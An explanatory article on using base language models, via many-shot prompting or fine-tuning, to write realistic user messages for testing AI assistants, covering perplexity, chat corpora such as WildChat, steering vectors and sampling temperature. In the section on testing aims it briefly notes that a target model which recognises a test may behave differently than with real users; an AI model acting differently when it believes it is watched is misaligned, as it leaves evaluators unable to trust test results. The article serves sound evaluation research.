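# Simulating realistic user messages with base language models to test AI assistants

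## Base models, assistants and the messages used to test them

In user simulation, one language model writes the user's side of a conversation so that testers can study how another model replies. Developers of AI assistants such as ChatGPT use it because real conversations are slow to collect and mostly private. The assistant under test is the *target model*, and the model that writes the user's messages is the *user simulator*. The simulator is usually an assistant instructed to play a user. Its messages tend to be tidier and more complete than what most people type, so some researchers instead use a base model, the kind of model that developers train further to make an assistant.

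### Next-token prediction and the chat format

A language model processes text as tokens, which are short pieces such as a common word, part of a rarer word or a punctuation mark. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. After "The capital of France is", a good model puts most of the probability on "Paris". To produce text, a program picks a token according to those probabilities, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers so that, across an enormous collection of web pages, books, code and forum posts, the model gives a higher probability to the token that actually came next.

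A *base model* is a model with only this training. It only continues text. After a question, it may produce an answer or four more questions, as on an exam sheet, because the collection contains both kinds of page. It can also continue a forum thread with a misspelled complaint, since the collection has plenty of those too.

Developers turn a base model into an *assistant model* by training it further. *WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual pipeline. After the initial training on text, developers fine-tune the model on examples of instructions with good responses. They then optionally apply reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's preferences between responses to steer the model towards the kind they like. The resulting model follows instructions, tries to be helpful and refuses harmful requests. It still predicts one token at a time, but the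 further training has changed which continuations are probable.

The model receives a single sequence of tokens, so developers record who wrote what with a chat format, a set of special markers that never occur in ordinary text. One marker opens the user's turn, another opens the assistant's, and a third closes a turn. When the user sends a message, the software wraps it in these markers, adds the one that opens the assistant's turn, and lets the model continue the sequence until it produces the closing marker.

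The same mechanism lets a model write the user's side of a conversation. If the sequence ends with the marker that opens the user's turn, the model will continue with a user's message, and how convincing that message is depends on what training made probable. *Flipping the Dialogue* (Naous, Laban and colleagues, 2025), which presents models trained specifically to write the user's side, describes base models as neutral starting points that further training can push towards either role.

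### Perplexity

Researchers need a number for how well a model predicts the way people write, and the standard one is perplexity. For a text of N tokens it is the exponential of minus the mean log-probability per token:

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × Σ log P(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) )

Here P(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) is the probability the model assigned to the i-th token given all the earlier ones. Suppose a user types "fix my cv", each word is one token, and the model assigned the three tokens probabilities of 0.08, 0.5 and 0.2. The natural logarithms are −2.526, −0.693 and −1.609. They sum to −4.828, the mean is −1.609, and exp(1.609) is 5. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among five equally likely tokens at each step.

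If the user instead mistypes the request as "fix my vc", and the last token has a probability of 0.002, the perplexity rises from 5 to about 23. A model whose training text contained a lot of hurried typing would give the typo a higher probability, so its perplexity would rise less. This is why Naous and colleagues compute perplexity on real users' messages. A lower perplexity means the model's predictions are closer to what people typed. But perplexity measures how well a model predicts existing text, which is not quite the same as how well it writes convincing new text. Also, because N counts tokens, comparisons are cleanest between models that split text into tokens in the same way.

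### WildChat and other records of real conversations

Companies keep most of what people type to chatbots on their own servers. Among public collections, researchers on user simulation most often use WildChat. Zhao and colleagues built it by putting two free chatbots, one using OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and the other GPT-4, on Hugging Face Spaces, a site that hosts small AI applications. Visitors needed no account, but they had to accept a data agreement and then click through a second notice that their data might be published. Between 9 April 2023 and 1 May 2024, the service gathered about a million conversations from some 205,000 IP addresses. A little over half of the turns are in English, with Chinese and Russian next. WildChat's peculiarities matter because it is so often used as the *reference corpus*, the body of real messages with which researchers compare simulated ones.

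"WildChat: 1M ChatGPT Interaction Logs in the Wild" gives several reasons its users may not represent the general population. Hugging Face visitors are likely to work in or around IT, and links to the service circulated on particular Reddit forums. Anonymity may also have attracted people who wanted to write things they would not write while logged in. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged about 6% of user turns, most of them for sexual content.

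Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, compared WildChat with the conversations of about 12,000 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot. Among people who used Copilot on ten days or fewer, programming accounted for 5.1% of conversations and creative writing for 3.5%. In the same light-use group in WildChat, the figures were 14.5% and 21.6%. By topic and purpose, WildChat's users as a whole looked most like Copilot's heaviest users. A later WildChat release with 4.8 million conversations also contains large numbers of prompts with identical templates for jobs such as translation, which look like the output of scripts. The gap between WildChat and Copilot is large enough that simulated messages shouldn't be called realistic just because they resemble WildChat, although Copilot is not a neutral sample either. It began as an add-on to a search engine, and simple look-ups made up about half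 or more of its traffic.

According to *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025), the service also passed only the text of the conversation to the underlying model, with no file inputs, tools or web browsing. So the corpus cannot show how people write when they have just attached a spreadsheet.

Two other corpora come up often. *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) released a million conversations with 25 models from a free website where visitors could pit models against each other. Many of its messages therefore come from sessions in which users "probe and compare models" (*How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?*, 2026). For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) paid 1,500 people from 75 countries to hold 8,011 conversations with 21 models, and asked them to steer most of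 these towards personal values or controversial subjects.

### What people send

Two real conversations in WildChat open with "make a ceer model paragraph" and "buying a car from a junkyard that hasnt ran since 1975". The second contains no request. The writer might want a price, a checklist for the mechanic or a warning about paperwork, so the assistant has to guess or ask. Zhao and colleagues observe that users often don't say explicitly what they want, so their prompts take more than one exchange to deal with. Naous and colleagues explain that typing takes effort, so people write a little, look at the reply and add what turns out to be missing.

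Users who continue a conversation usually write short messages. Liu, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Users, Real Differences*, selected a thousand conversations in which someone spent four or more turns on a single task. The users averaged seven turns and 150 words per conversation, or about 21 words a turn. These users were more persistent than most, since roughly 59% of WildChat conversations end after one exchange.

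The description "short" also needs qualifying. The mean user message in WildChat is 296 tokens long, but the standard deviation is over 1,600, which suggests that a small number of people raised the mean by pasting in essays, transcripts or whole files of code. A simulator that matched only the average length would not resemble the users who type a few words or those who paste in several pages. Length also varies by corpus. *Search Arena* (2025), a collection of conversations with search-enabled models, has an average prompt length of 57.1, compared with 594.9 for the larger WildChat release.

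*WaLLM* (2025), a study of a chatbot on WhatsApp, found spelling errors in 9% of free-form queries. It also found that 11% of questions were ambiguous because of missing context or spelling. These figures come from one service, but they suggest that putting a typo in every simulated message would be unrealistic.

Leaving things out is more common, and the habit seems to be growing. In *How To Do Things With Prompts*, Šekrst and Karlić (2026) compared 1,000 English ChatGPT prompts from 2023 with 1,000 from 2025. Among requests for a task, the share that didn't name the action the user wanted rose from 37.1% to 52.0%. Part of the increase comes from follow-up messages such as "Continue", which depend on earlier messages, but the share also rose among opening messages, from 32.4% to 44.6%. Sentence fragments and pasted text without any instruction rose from about 8% to about 17% of all requests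 and questions, while words like "please" became rarer. The prompts come from *ShareChat* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), a collection of 142,808 conversations gathered from links users had made public, so it includes only conversations that people chose to share. If the trend is real, WildChat, whose main release stops in May 2024, probably understates how much users now leave out.

Transcripts of customers chatting with human staff are no substitute for messages written to chatbots. In *Mind the Gap*, Zhang and Yu (2025) had a model score both kinds of message. Messages to human agents scored 5.3% higher for grammar and 14.5% higher for politeness, but scores for clarity and informativeness did not differ significantly. A simulator can therefore make its users blunt without making their messages unclear.

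The following pair, invented for illustration, puts one request in two forms. An assistant model playing a user might write:

> Hello! I moved out of my rented flat in Leeds six weeks ago, and my landlord has not yet returned my £900 deposit. Could you please explain my rights and help me draft a polite but firm email asking for it back?

A person on a bus might write:

> landlord wont give depsoit back its been 6 weeks

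The missing information matters more than the typo. The hurried version omits the amount and the country, which determines the law that applies, and it doesn't indicate whether the writer wants advice, a letter or sympathy. The writer would supply some of this later, perhaps as "uk" and then "can u just write it". The hurried version tests whether a target model can detect that it needs the country, which the tidy version doesn't test.

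### Why the tester's aim changes the messages

Testers send messages to a target model for two reasons. One is to estimate how it will behave in ordinary use, such as how often it will invent a fact or refuse a harmless request. The other is to find rare but serious failures before the public does.

An estimate of the overall failure rate needs a fair sample of messages, because that rate is an average over the kinds of message people send, weighted by how common each kind is. In another invented example, a target model fails on 2% of complete requests and 10% of vague ones. If half of real requests are vague, its true failure rate is 6%. A test set in which only a tenth of the requests are vague would give an estimate of 2.8%, less than half the true rate, even if every message in it could pass for a real one.

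Fair samples are a poor way to find rare failures because they have to be very large. In the OpenAI study *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) drew about 100,000 WildChat conversations and had newer models write a new final reply to each. One failure in a sample of that size corresponds to a rate of 0.001%, but the sample has a 95% chance of including a failure only if the true rate is at least about 0.003%. The chance of missing a failure with rate p in n independent tries is (1 − p)ⁿ, which drops to 5% when n times p reaches about 3. A failure that occurs once in a million conversations would therefore take about three million samples to catch with that confidence, while an assistant that holds a hundred million conversations a day would produce it about a hundred times daily.

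Testers looking for rare failures therefore target suspected weaknesses instead of sampling typical messages. If they suspect that an assistant gives bad advice to people who mention their distress only in passing, they write hundreds of messages to test for it. Because they chose these messages for their difficulty, the share that produces a failure doesn't estimate how often the assistant fails in ordinary use. The messages also don't need to match the proportions of typos or topics in ordinary use. Each message should still be realistic, because users may never meet a failure that only an absurd prompt can trigger, and a target model that recognises a test may behave differently than it would with a customer.

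These two aims require different things of a user simulator. A simulator used to estimate ordinary behaviour should reproduce the whole mix of user messages, including the dull ones. In Sheahan and Carroll's WildChat sample, for example, 3% of conversations consisted of a single message containing only a greeting, so the test should include such greetings at about that rate. In a search for rare failures, nearly all of those greetings would be wasted. The simulator instead has to take an *intent*, a short description of what the simulated user wants, and turn it into a believable message, however unusual the intent is.

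## Why assistant models write unlike real users

Most testers use a *prompted assistant*, an assistant model told to play the user, because it needs no extra training and handles complicated intents well. But its messages are easy to tell from real ones, and asking it to write more carelessly makes little difference.

### How prompted assistants behave

In 2025, Naous and colleagues tested four assistant models prompted to act as users: OpenAI's GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini, and two of Meta's Llama models, with 1 and 8 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). They told each model to spread its request over several turns, keep its messages short and make an occasional typo, without overdoing any of this. They ran 2,000 opening messages from each model through Pangram, an AI-text detector that estimates how likely it is that a person wrote a passage. Real users'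 messages scored 90% on average, while GPT-4o's scored 3.3% and none of the other three models scored above 0.2%.

All of these messages were 50 to 200 tokens long, because the detector needs that much text, so the result doesn't cover messages of three or four words. It also doesn't show whether the models left out the requested typos or put a few into sentences that still read like an assistant's.

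The assistants' vocabulary was narrower too. On a measure of how much the wording varied between opening messages, real users scored 94% and the four assistants scored between 66% and 81%. The assistants also reused words from their instructions. Not counting common words such as "the", the overlap between their messages and the intent was 8% to 24%, compared with 1.7% for real users.

To test whether simulators would stay in the user's role, the researchers started 2,000 conversations with a multiple-choice question from the user, and the target model replied that it wasn't sure and asked the user for the answer. Someone who has just asked a question usually can't answer it, but GPT-4o-mini answered in 20% of cases, the two Llama models in 22% and 37%, and GPT-4o in 61%. In a similar test, the target model suggested a different topic, and the simulators kept to their original question in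 55% to 89% of cases. Neither test includes a figure for real users, some of whom would surely guess or accept a change of subject.

Prompted assistants were also poor at ending conversations at the right point. Naous and colleagues measured this with an F1 score out of 100, which is high only if a simulator ends conversations where the real users did and nowhere else. The best of the four prompted assistants scored 15.3, and GPT-4o scored 1.4.

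The current generation does only slightly better. In *Towards User Simulators That Stay on Task and Still Sound Natural*, Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026) prompted six assistants to simulate users with 2,000 intents from WildChat, using much the same prompting approach as in 2025. They ran four conversations for each intent and checked them with three detectors, including a newer version of Pangram. A conversation passed as natural if any detector rated the user at least 50% likely to be real. Even under this generous rule, the best of the six assistants passed only about one time in ten.

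| Simulated or real user | Passed as natural | Median words per piece of information | Turns that only repeated information | Conversations the user ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 10.2% | 83 | 45.1% | 49.8% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 4.9% | 96 | 47.8% | 45.5% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 4.9% | 77 | 47.2% | 63.5% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 2.8% | 99 | 35.8% | 91.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.6% | 190 | 43.2% | 48.5% |
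| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2.1% | 127 | 57.4% | 21.8% |
| Real users | 100% | 34 | 33.3% | 100% (by definition) |

Some faults have changed since 2025. Qwen3.5-9B ended nine in ten conversations, although Gul and colleagues counted any explicit ending, whether or not a person would have stopped there. GPT-4o tended to state each piece of information only once, whereas most newer assistants repeat themselves more than people do. People also repeat themselves often, so a simulator that never did would be unrealistic too.

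Wordiness remains the clearest difference. Real users conveyed a piece of information in 34 words, and the most concise assistant used more than twice as many. Assistants also reveal too much of the task too early. In conversations of up to six turns, GPT-5.6-Luna and DeepSeek-V4-Pro revealed 70% to 77% of it in the first message, compared with 56% for real users.

GPT-5.6-Sol passed 36% of the time when the intent contained one piece of information, but only 4% when it contained four, perhaps partly because longer conversations give a detector more evidence. Many conversations also failed for other reasons, such as leaving out part of the task or never ending. Only 6.7% of Sol's conversations met all of the researchers' criteria, and a hundred usable ones cost an estimated $205.

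### What assistant training does to style

Kang (2026) argues in the doctoral dissertation *User Simulation via Language Models* that these failures come from choosing the wrong kind of model. A base model can write in many people's voices, but assistant training concentrates the probability on one of them.

The mathematics of reinforcement learning shows why. Developers usually penalise the model for moving too far from its starting point, and under that penalty the best possible result has a known form. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, use it to explain their own findings:

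new probability of x ∝ base probability of x × exp( r(x) / β )

Here x is a piece of text, r(x) is its reward, and β sets how strongly the penalty keeps the model close to its starting point. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a base model writes a hurried version of some text 60% of the time and a tidy version 40% of the time, and that the hurried version has a reward of 1 and the tidy version a reward of 3. The tidy version's share rises to 83% if β is 1 and to 97% if β is 0.5, so the model can still produce the hurried version but seldom does.

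Raters score the assistant's replies, not users' messages, so the formula explains tidy user messages only if the habit carries over to other kinds of writing, and it seems to. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (Anand, Singh and colleagues, 2026) compared how base models and their assistant versions continued the same human-written openings of essays, news articles, scientific abstracts, stories and opinion pieces. It kept only continuations within 20% of the length of the human original. The detector Pangram flagged 98.5% of the assistants' continuations as AI-written and 9.2% of the base models'. Another detector, GPTZero, flagged 84.5% and 2.9%.

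Since machines wrote both sets, the detectors must be responding mainly to something that assistant training adds. By the same reasoning, a base model's low score shows only that it doesn't write like an assistant, not that it writes like a person. None of the texts were chat messages. Anand and colleagues also screened out incoherent continuations from the base models, so their figures describe only the coherent ones.

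Naous and colleagues suspect a second cause, synthetic training data. Developers often train assistants on examples that other models wrote, and these may have little in common with what users type. None of these studies isolated that effect, but Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025) offer some indirect evidence in *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*. They gave models the first 500 words of British English texts and compared the continuations with the originals on six dimensions of style. On one dimension, most models relied less on the situation to make their references clear and spelled them out more than the originals did. Assistants also do this when prompted to write user messages.

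The older base model davinci-002 did well on that dimension, and Milička and colleagues note that it predates training on other models' output. But the base version of Llama 3.1 came closest to the originals overall, even though its training text may include such output. This suggests that assistant training makes it harder for a model to imitate human writing than machine-written text in the base model's training data does. It is still unclear how much of the effect of assistant training comes from synthetic examples. The advantage of base models may not extend to other languages, as most of them couldn't produce coherent Czech.

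### Predicting what people do

Assistant models differ from real users in behavior as well as style. Kang argues that an assistant playing a user acts out its own idea of how a user ought to behave. Shapira and colleagues tested a similar idea on decisions in games. They gave 120 pairs of base and assistant models the record of a game so far and recorded the probabilities each model assigned to the next move, such as accepting or rejecting an offer. They then correlated these probabilities with 10,050 choices people made in bargaining, persuasion, negotiation and two repeated games of cooperation and coordination.

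The base model predicted people's behavior better than the assistant in 213 of 235 valid comparisons. But the assistant predicted better in 57 of 71 comparisons on one-round games and in 62 of 90 on choices between lotteries. Even in bargaining, negotiation and persuasion, assistants did better on the first round and fell behind from the second. Shapira and colleagues conclude that assistant training makes models *normative*, meaning that they predict the conduct people approve of. These predictions work when people behave roughly as textbooks recommend, but fail once people bluff, retaliate or hold grudges.

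If the same holds for conversations, assistant models prompted to play users should be least realistic in later messages, when the user reacts to an unhelpful reply. This prediction extrapolates from moves in a game, and it can't explain why detectors recognise even the models' opening messages.

The evidence on users' messages is less consistent. Kang reports that base models predicted human messages better than assistants did across seven model families and five collections of conversations, including WildChat. But Naous and colleagues found the reverse for Llama. When given the user's intent, the 8-billion-parameter base model had a perplexity of 48 on WildChat users' messages, against 21 for its assistant version. The prompt's format may explain some of this disagreement. In Shapira and colleagues' game study, base models put about 90% of their probability on valid moves when the prompt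 ended in a structured format, but less than 10% with a simpler ending. An unfamiliar chat format could have hurt the base Llama in the same way.

### The assistant role inside the model

As a model processes a token, each of its layers produces a list of numbers called activations. Researchers can look for a direction in these numbers that corresponds to some trait, then add or remove it while the model writes. Anand and colleagues subtracted the average activations of base models from those of their assistant versions and removed the resulting direction. In eight of eleven models, the share of texts that Pangram flagged fell by 73 to 98 percentage points, while removing random directions had no such effect. In two others it fell by less than six points, so a single direction doesn't always capture the style.

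Jeong, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector*, looked for the role of the user. They selected 720 real conversations on varied subjects and had a small open model, Qwen 3.5 9B, reflect on each one twice, once as the user and once as the assistant. Both reflections concern the same conversation, so subtracting one from the other cancels most of the subject matter and leaves the difference in role:

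v = average over conversations of ( h_user − h_assistant )

Here h stands for the activations at a chosen layer as the reflection begins. To steer the model towards the user's role, the researchers added this "role vector" to its activations at every token:

h′ = h + α × ‖h‖ × v / ‖v‖

The bars denote length, so when α is 0.3 the push is 30% as long as the activations themselves.

In the first test, the model wrote requests for 100 goals without any instruction to sound like a user. A second language model graded the requests from 1 to 5 for brevity, informality and how gradually they revealed information. At one of the most responsive layers, steering raised the average from 1.51 to 3.76, a higher score than the model got when prompted to write like a user. Steering in the opposite direction lowered it to 1.05. So the model represents the two roles differently, and the difference affects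 how it writes. However, the steered request that Jeong and colleagues print, about flat-pack furniture, is shorter than the unsteered version but still carefully worded, ending with "Could you please guide me through the process?"

In longer conversations, steering made the model more like users in general, but not much more like any particular user. The researchers gave it 735 WildChat conversations and asked it after each turn whether the user would leave. The model predicted a departure in 48% of conversations without steering and in 67% with steering at full strength. But it picked the right turn in at most 5.9% of cases, and strong steering made it predict that many users would leave after the first reply.

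Jeong and colleagues also had the model play a struggling student in maths tutoring and compared it with real students. Real students expressed doubt in 34% of their messages and made mistakes in 10%. The unsteered model was fairly close, at 39% and 13%, while the strongly steered one reached 57% and 25%. But steering raised misunderstandings from 4% to 19%, near the real figure of 22%. Both versions asked for clarification in about three-quarters of their messages, compared with 37% for real students. Most of these results come from one model and rely on other models as graders.

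### Prompts and profiles

In the same tutoring test, a detailed prompt helped far more than steering. On a five-point scale of similarity to the real student, steering raised Qwen's overall score from 2.61 to 2.73. A prompt with step-by-step reasoning scored 2.57 alone. Adding a profile of the student's writing and behaviour raised the score to 3.43, and adding the length of the real messages raised it to 3.50. The full prompt raised GPT 5.4 from 2.75 to 3.59 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash from 3.05 to 3.73.

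The simulator made these gains with a profile and message lengths that described the student it had to imitate. A tester who already has such a record can use it, but inventing realistic profiles for users nobody has observed is harder, and this experiment didn't test it. Profiles and steering also interfere with each other. When Jeong and colleagues combined strong steering with a writing profile, similarity fell from 3.49 to 3.20, because the push towards users in general outweighed the individual's profile.

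Broad instructions about character achieve less. Shapira and colleagues asked models to predict decisions as a naive, selfish or emotional player, among other variations, and base models still won 959 of 1,003 comparisons. Raising the temperature, which makes a model choose less probable tokens more often, had no consistent effect on style in tests by Milička and colleagues. Reminding the model of its role as an assistant did change its style. When they added the long system prompt that OpenAI used for ChatGPT to the instruction to continue the text, GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote English in a markedly different style than it did with a minimal prompt.

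Someone may yet find a much better general prompt. Naous and colleagues chose theirs by its perplexity on WildChat, but they report no perplexities for the GPT models, so they probably tuned it on other models. Gul and colleagues followed the same strategy. These results show how current assistants respond to one family of prompts, and the assistants might do better with others.

### Do better assistants make worse simulators?

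Naous and colleagues claim in their abstract that better assistants make worse user simulators, but their results are mixed. GPT-4o left the user's role three times as often as GPT-4o-mini, abandoned its assigned intent more often (29% against 11%) and was worse at ending conversations. But it also used a wider vocabulary, copied less from the intent and scored slightly more human-like on Pangram, an AI-text detector. GPT-4o therefore did worse on three measures and better on three, although the text of the paper lists only two in its favor.

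The two Llama assistants each scored better on three measures, and half of the differences were smaller than a tenth of a point. There is stronger evidence that the larger model is worse at imitating users: it predicted WildChat users' messages less well, with a perplexity of 21 against 16 for the smaller model. It was also a worse starting point for fine-tuning on real users' messages. But the two models come from different releases, Llama 3 and Llama 3.2, so size may not be the reason.

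The 2026 results don't support the claim as a general rule. GPT-5.6-Sol, the strongest of the prompted assistants that Gul and colleagues tested, was also the most natural, with twice the pass rate of the cheaper GPT-5.6-Luna. Yet DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored half a point below Llama-3.1-8B, a far less capable assistant. In the tutoring test without profiles, Gemini 3 Flash, one of Google's lighter models, resembled real students more than GPT 5.4 did. Milička and colleagues also found that newer or larger models were not necessarily closer to human style. Kang cites work by Zhou and colleagues in which more capable models were no closer to real users on τ-Bench, a test of AI agents that deal with customers.

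All of this fits a more modest statement in the discussion section of Naous and colleagues' paper, that stronger assistants are "not necessarily better user simulators". A model that writes more naturally can also leave out more of the information the task requires. GPT-5.6-Sol conveyed about 80% of the information in its intents on average, while Luna, Kimi-K2.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro conveyed 85% or 86%. A tester who has to use a prompted assistant should therefore measure both naturalness and the share of information conveyed, on the kind of task the test involves, rather than pick the best assistant.

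## Prompting a base model to write user messages

A base model only continues text, so testers have to give it the beginning of a document in which a user's message comes next. In *many-shot prompting*, that beginning consists of dozens of real messages, each preceded by a short description, and ends with a description of the message the tester wants. The method needs no training, and its messages can be much harder to tell from real ones than those of a prompted assistant, but it is less reliable at producing the message described.

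### A document instead of an instruction

If a tester gives a base model the sentence "Write a message from a tenant whose landlord is keeping the deposit", the model continues with whatever tends to follow such a sentence in its training text, perhaps a polished sample letter or more exercises for a writing class. It is unlikely to produce a hurried message to a chatbot, because people who type such messages don't put an instruction above them.

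Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, which covers the same experiments as a chapter of Kang's dissertation, treat a base model as a mixture of the people who wrote its training text. In simplified form:

P(message | context) = Σ P(message | context, z) × P(z | context)

Here z is a possible writer with particular beliefs, moods and aims, and the sum is over all possible writers. The context affects the message partly by changing how probable each writer is.

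The same reasoning applies to kinds of document. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a prompt could come from a textbook of sample letters or a log of real chats, and that its opening lines make the textbook 50 times as probable. If each real message that follows is twice as probable in a log as in a textbook, six messages multiply the odds of the log by 2⁶, or 64, making it more probable than the textbook. A few more messages make the textbook very unlikely. Real models don't follow this calculation exactly, and Kang and colleagues present their formula as an ideal that would require representative training text and perfect training. But the formula explains why examples work where an instruction fails.

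Two messages generated from the same description can seem to come from different people. A description such as "a tenant wants a deposit back" fits millions of writers, and each run in effect picks another one. This variety is useful for a set of opening messages, but in a longer conversation the simulator needs all the earlier messages in its input, or the tenant may change personality halfway through. Kang and colleagues suggest keeping a base model to one person by giving it a long first-person life story or samples of that person's messages.

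### Building the prompt

The tester first removes near-duplicates from a collection of real messages. Naous and colleagues found that a single template accounted for 81,196 of the 478,498 English conversations they took from WildChat. A random sample of 64 examples from the uncleaned collection would include about eleven copies of it, and the base model would learn to write many similar messages. Removing the near-duplicates left 384,336 conversations.

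The tester then draws the examples at random to reproduce ordinary use, or from one domain if the test concerns a specific subject, such as medical questions. The tester must leave out any message that will later be used to check realism, and should also leave out other messages by the same person, since the model could otherwise score well by copying that person's habits. Length is also a constraint, since 64 messages at WildChat's average of 296 tokens take up about 19,000 tokens, not counting the descriptions. Dropping the longest messages saves space but removes examples of users pasting in long text, such as essays.

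Next, each example needs a description, which an assistant model can write. Naous and colleagues gave GPT-4o the whole conversation and three handwritten samples, and asked it for the user's general goal without the details. They had found in early trials that a simulator given no intent can't be directed towards a task, while one given an intent with every detail just repeats those details. They were preparing data for fine-tuning, but the same trade-off applies to a prompt.

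In a many-shot prompt, the model also picks up how the descriptions relate to the messages. If the descriptions often mention details that the messages leave out, such as the country or the sum of money, the model tends to leave out such details too, but if every description lists exactly what its message contains, the model tends to include everything in the new description. The new description should therefore be produced by the same process as the others.

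A very short version of the finished prompt might look like this. Both messages are real ones from WildChat, and the descriptions are invented:

```
Description: The user is interested in a car that has stood unused for decades.
Prompt: buying a car from a junkyard that hasnt ran since 1975
===
Description: The user wants a paragraph written to a set model.
Prompt: make a ceer model paragraph
===
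Description: The user wants a deposit back from a landlord.
Prompt:
```

The prompt ends directly after the last colon. Even a trailing space can cause problems, because many models treat a space as part of the word that follows it, so text that ends in a space is unusual to continue from.

The base model now writes a message and usually the "===" after it. With no signal to stop there, it then writes a fourth description and a fourth message, so a program has to cut the text at the first "===". The stop marker should be something users almost never type. A blank line would be a poor choice because it would cut off pasted emails and code after the first paragraph.

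### Filtering the drafts

Some drafts will be unusable, so testers generate several for each description and choose among them. In one version of this, which Kang and colleagues call a *tandem model*, the base model writes a pool of candidates and an assistant model picks one without changing it. The ban on rewriting matters because the assistant would probably tidy the message.

Selection did little harm in these experiments, although it could also favour tidy messages. Kang and colleagues used MAUVE to measure how similar the generated messages were, as a set, to real ones from Reddit, LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat. MAUVE runs from 0 to 1 and falls if a model misses some kinds of human message or writes kinds that people don't. Base models scored 0.95 to 0.97, and the tandem models scored almost the same. In a separate test on travel bookings and similar tasks, the researchers compared sequences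 of three conversational moves, such as requests and answers, with those in human dialogues. The tandem model's sequences diverged from the human ones by 0.280, where 0 means identical, compared with 0.325 to 0.331 for the larger base models and 0.321 to 0.389 for their assistant versions.

A filter that checks whether the message matches its description is riskier. A judge model may reject "landlord wont give depsoit back" because it doesn't mention the six weeks in the description, although a real user might leave them out. If half of the drafts are vague, and the judge accepts 90% of the complete ones and 45% of the vague ones, only a third of the accepted messages will be vague. Asking the judge whether the message contradicts the description is safer than asking whether it covers everything.

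Removing duplicates also requires care. Real users often send greetings and one-word follow-ups such as "hi" or "continue", so repeats of these are not a fault, and a program that deletes every repeated message would remove them. If two messages of 80 words are identical, though, that is almost certainly a fault.

### Temperature

Before it picks each token, the program can make the model's probabilities more or less even. If the model gives token i a probability of pᵢ, then at temperature T the program uses

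pᵢ(T) = pᵢ^(1/T) / Σ pⱼ^(1/T)

where the sum runs over all possible tokens. At a temperature of 1 the probabilities stay as they are. Lower temperatures favour the likeliest tokens, and higher ones give unlikely tokens a better chance.

Suppose a message so far reads "landlord wont give back my", and the model gives "deposit" a probability of 90%, "money" 8% and "depsoit" 2%. For simplicity, each word is one token and there are no other options. The last column shows the chance of at least one misspelling in a message of 20 such words.

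| Temperature | "deposit" | "money" | "depsoit" | At least one misspelling in 20 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 99.2% | 0.8% | 0.05% | 1% |
| 0.7 | 96.5% | 3.0% | 0.4% | 8% |
| 1 | 90% | 8% | 2% | 33% |
| 1.5 | 78.2% | 15.6% | 6.2% | 72% |

A temperature of 0.7, which is ordinary for an assistant, removes about four in five of the misspellings here. Top-p sampling, another common setting, can remove them all. It keeps only the most likely tokens, adding them in order until their probabilities reach a chosen total, such as 95%. In the example, "deposit" and "money" already reach 98%, so "depsoit" could never appear.

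Raising the temperature is a poor way to get more typos, because it makes every unlikely token more likely, including words that make no sense in the sentence. After a few nonsensical words, a base model tends to continue with more nonsense. A temperature of 1 is the natural starting point because it samples tokens with the probabilities the model learned.

This temperature may still not be the best setting. Kang compared how well models predicted real users' messages with how well they predicted their own. On LMSYS-Chat-1M, the base version of Mistral Small, with 24 billion parameters, had a perplexity of 3.3 on the real messages and 7.3 on its own. (These figures convert the log-probabilities that Kang reports.) Its messages were therefore more erratic than real ones, and a slightly lower temperature might have suited that corpus better. On DialOp, a collection of planning dialogues between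 people, the base version of Qwen3-14B had a perplexity of 11.9 on the human messages and 10.3 on its own, which gives no reason to lower the temperature. Testers can choose a temperature by trying a few and comparing the drafts with real messages they have set aside.

### The Anthropic Fellows' comparison

In 2026, researchers in the Anthropic Fellows Program compared several ways to generate user messages from descriptions. They prompted Llama 3.1 405B Base with 64 examples, each pairing a description with a message. They also fine-tuned two base models on such pairs, using 200,000 for Llama 3.1 70B and 20,000 for DeepSeek V3.1 Base. For comparison, they asked an assistant model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to write a realistic message for each description, both without examples and with many.

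The first test used 100 WildChat prompts that had not been used as examples or training data. All three base models wrote prompts that were substantially harder to distinguish from the real ones than Haiku's were. Even with 64 examples, Haiku did much worse than Llama 405B with the same number. Many-shot prompting of a base model, which needs no training, was therefore enough to clearly beat an assistant on realism.

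The many-shot model followed the descriptions less well than the two fine-tuned models, according to a judge model that checked whether each prompt matched its description. DeepSeek followed them best, although it was fine-tuned on a tenth as many pairs as the smaller Llama.

The second test used 45 prompts that one of the Fellows had sent to Claude Code, an assistant that edits files and runs programs. Haiku wrote the descriptions. Every generator did worse than on WildChat. DeepSeek did best on both realism and following the description, and the many-shot Llama transferred poorly. The ranking is tentative because the margins of error were large, with only 45 prompts from one person.

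Realism scores also depend on how the judge is asked. Some studies have a judge model choose the more realistic of two texts, one real and one generated. *Measuring eval awareness* found that this often makes generated texts look more realistic than when the same judge scores each text on its own. If this inflation affects all generators about equally, it matters less for ranking them than for claiming that their prompts pass as real. The many-shot Llama also made opening messages more realistic when used in an auditing tool, but not the conversations as a whole.

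### What the gap between Haiku and Llama shows

Assistant training may not explain the gap. Both models saw the same kind of examples, but Haiku and Llama come from different developers and differ in size and training text. They also received the examples differently. Llama was given a document to continue, while Haiku was given a request with the examples as reference material, and it replied in the role in which it normally writes like an assistant. The Fellows suggested only as a guess that base models are better, and added that much could depend on the kind of further training.

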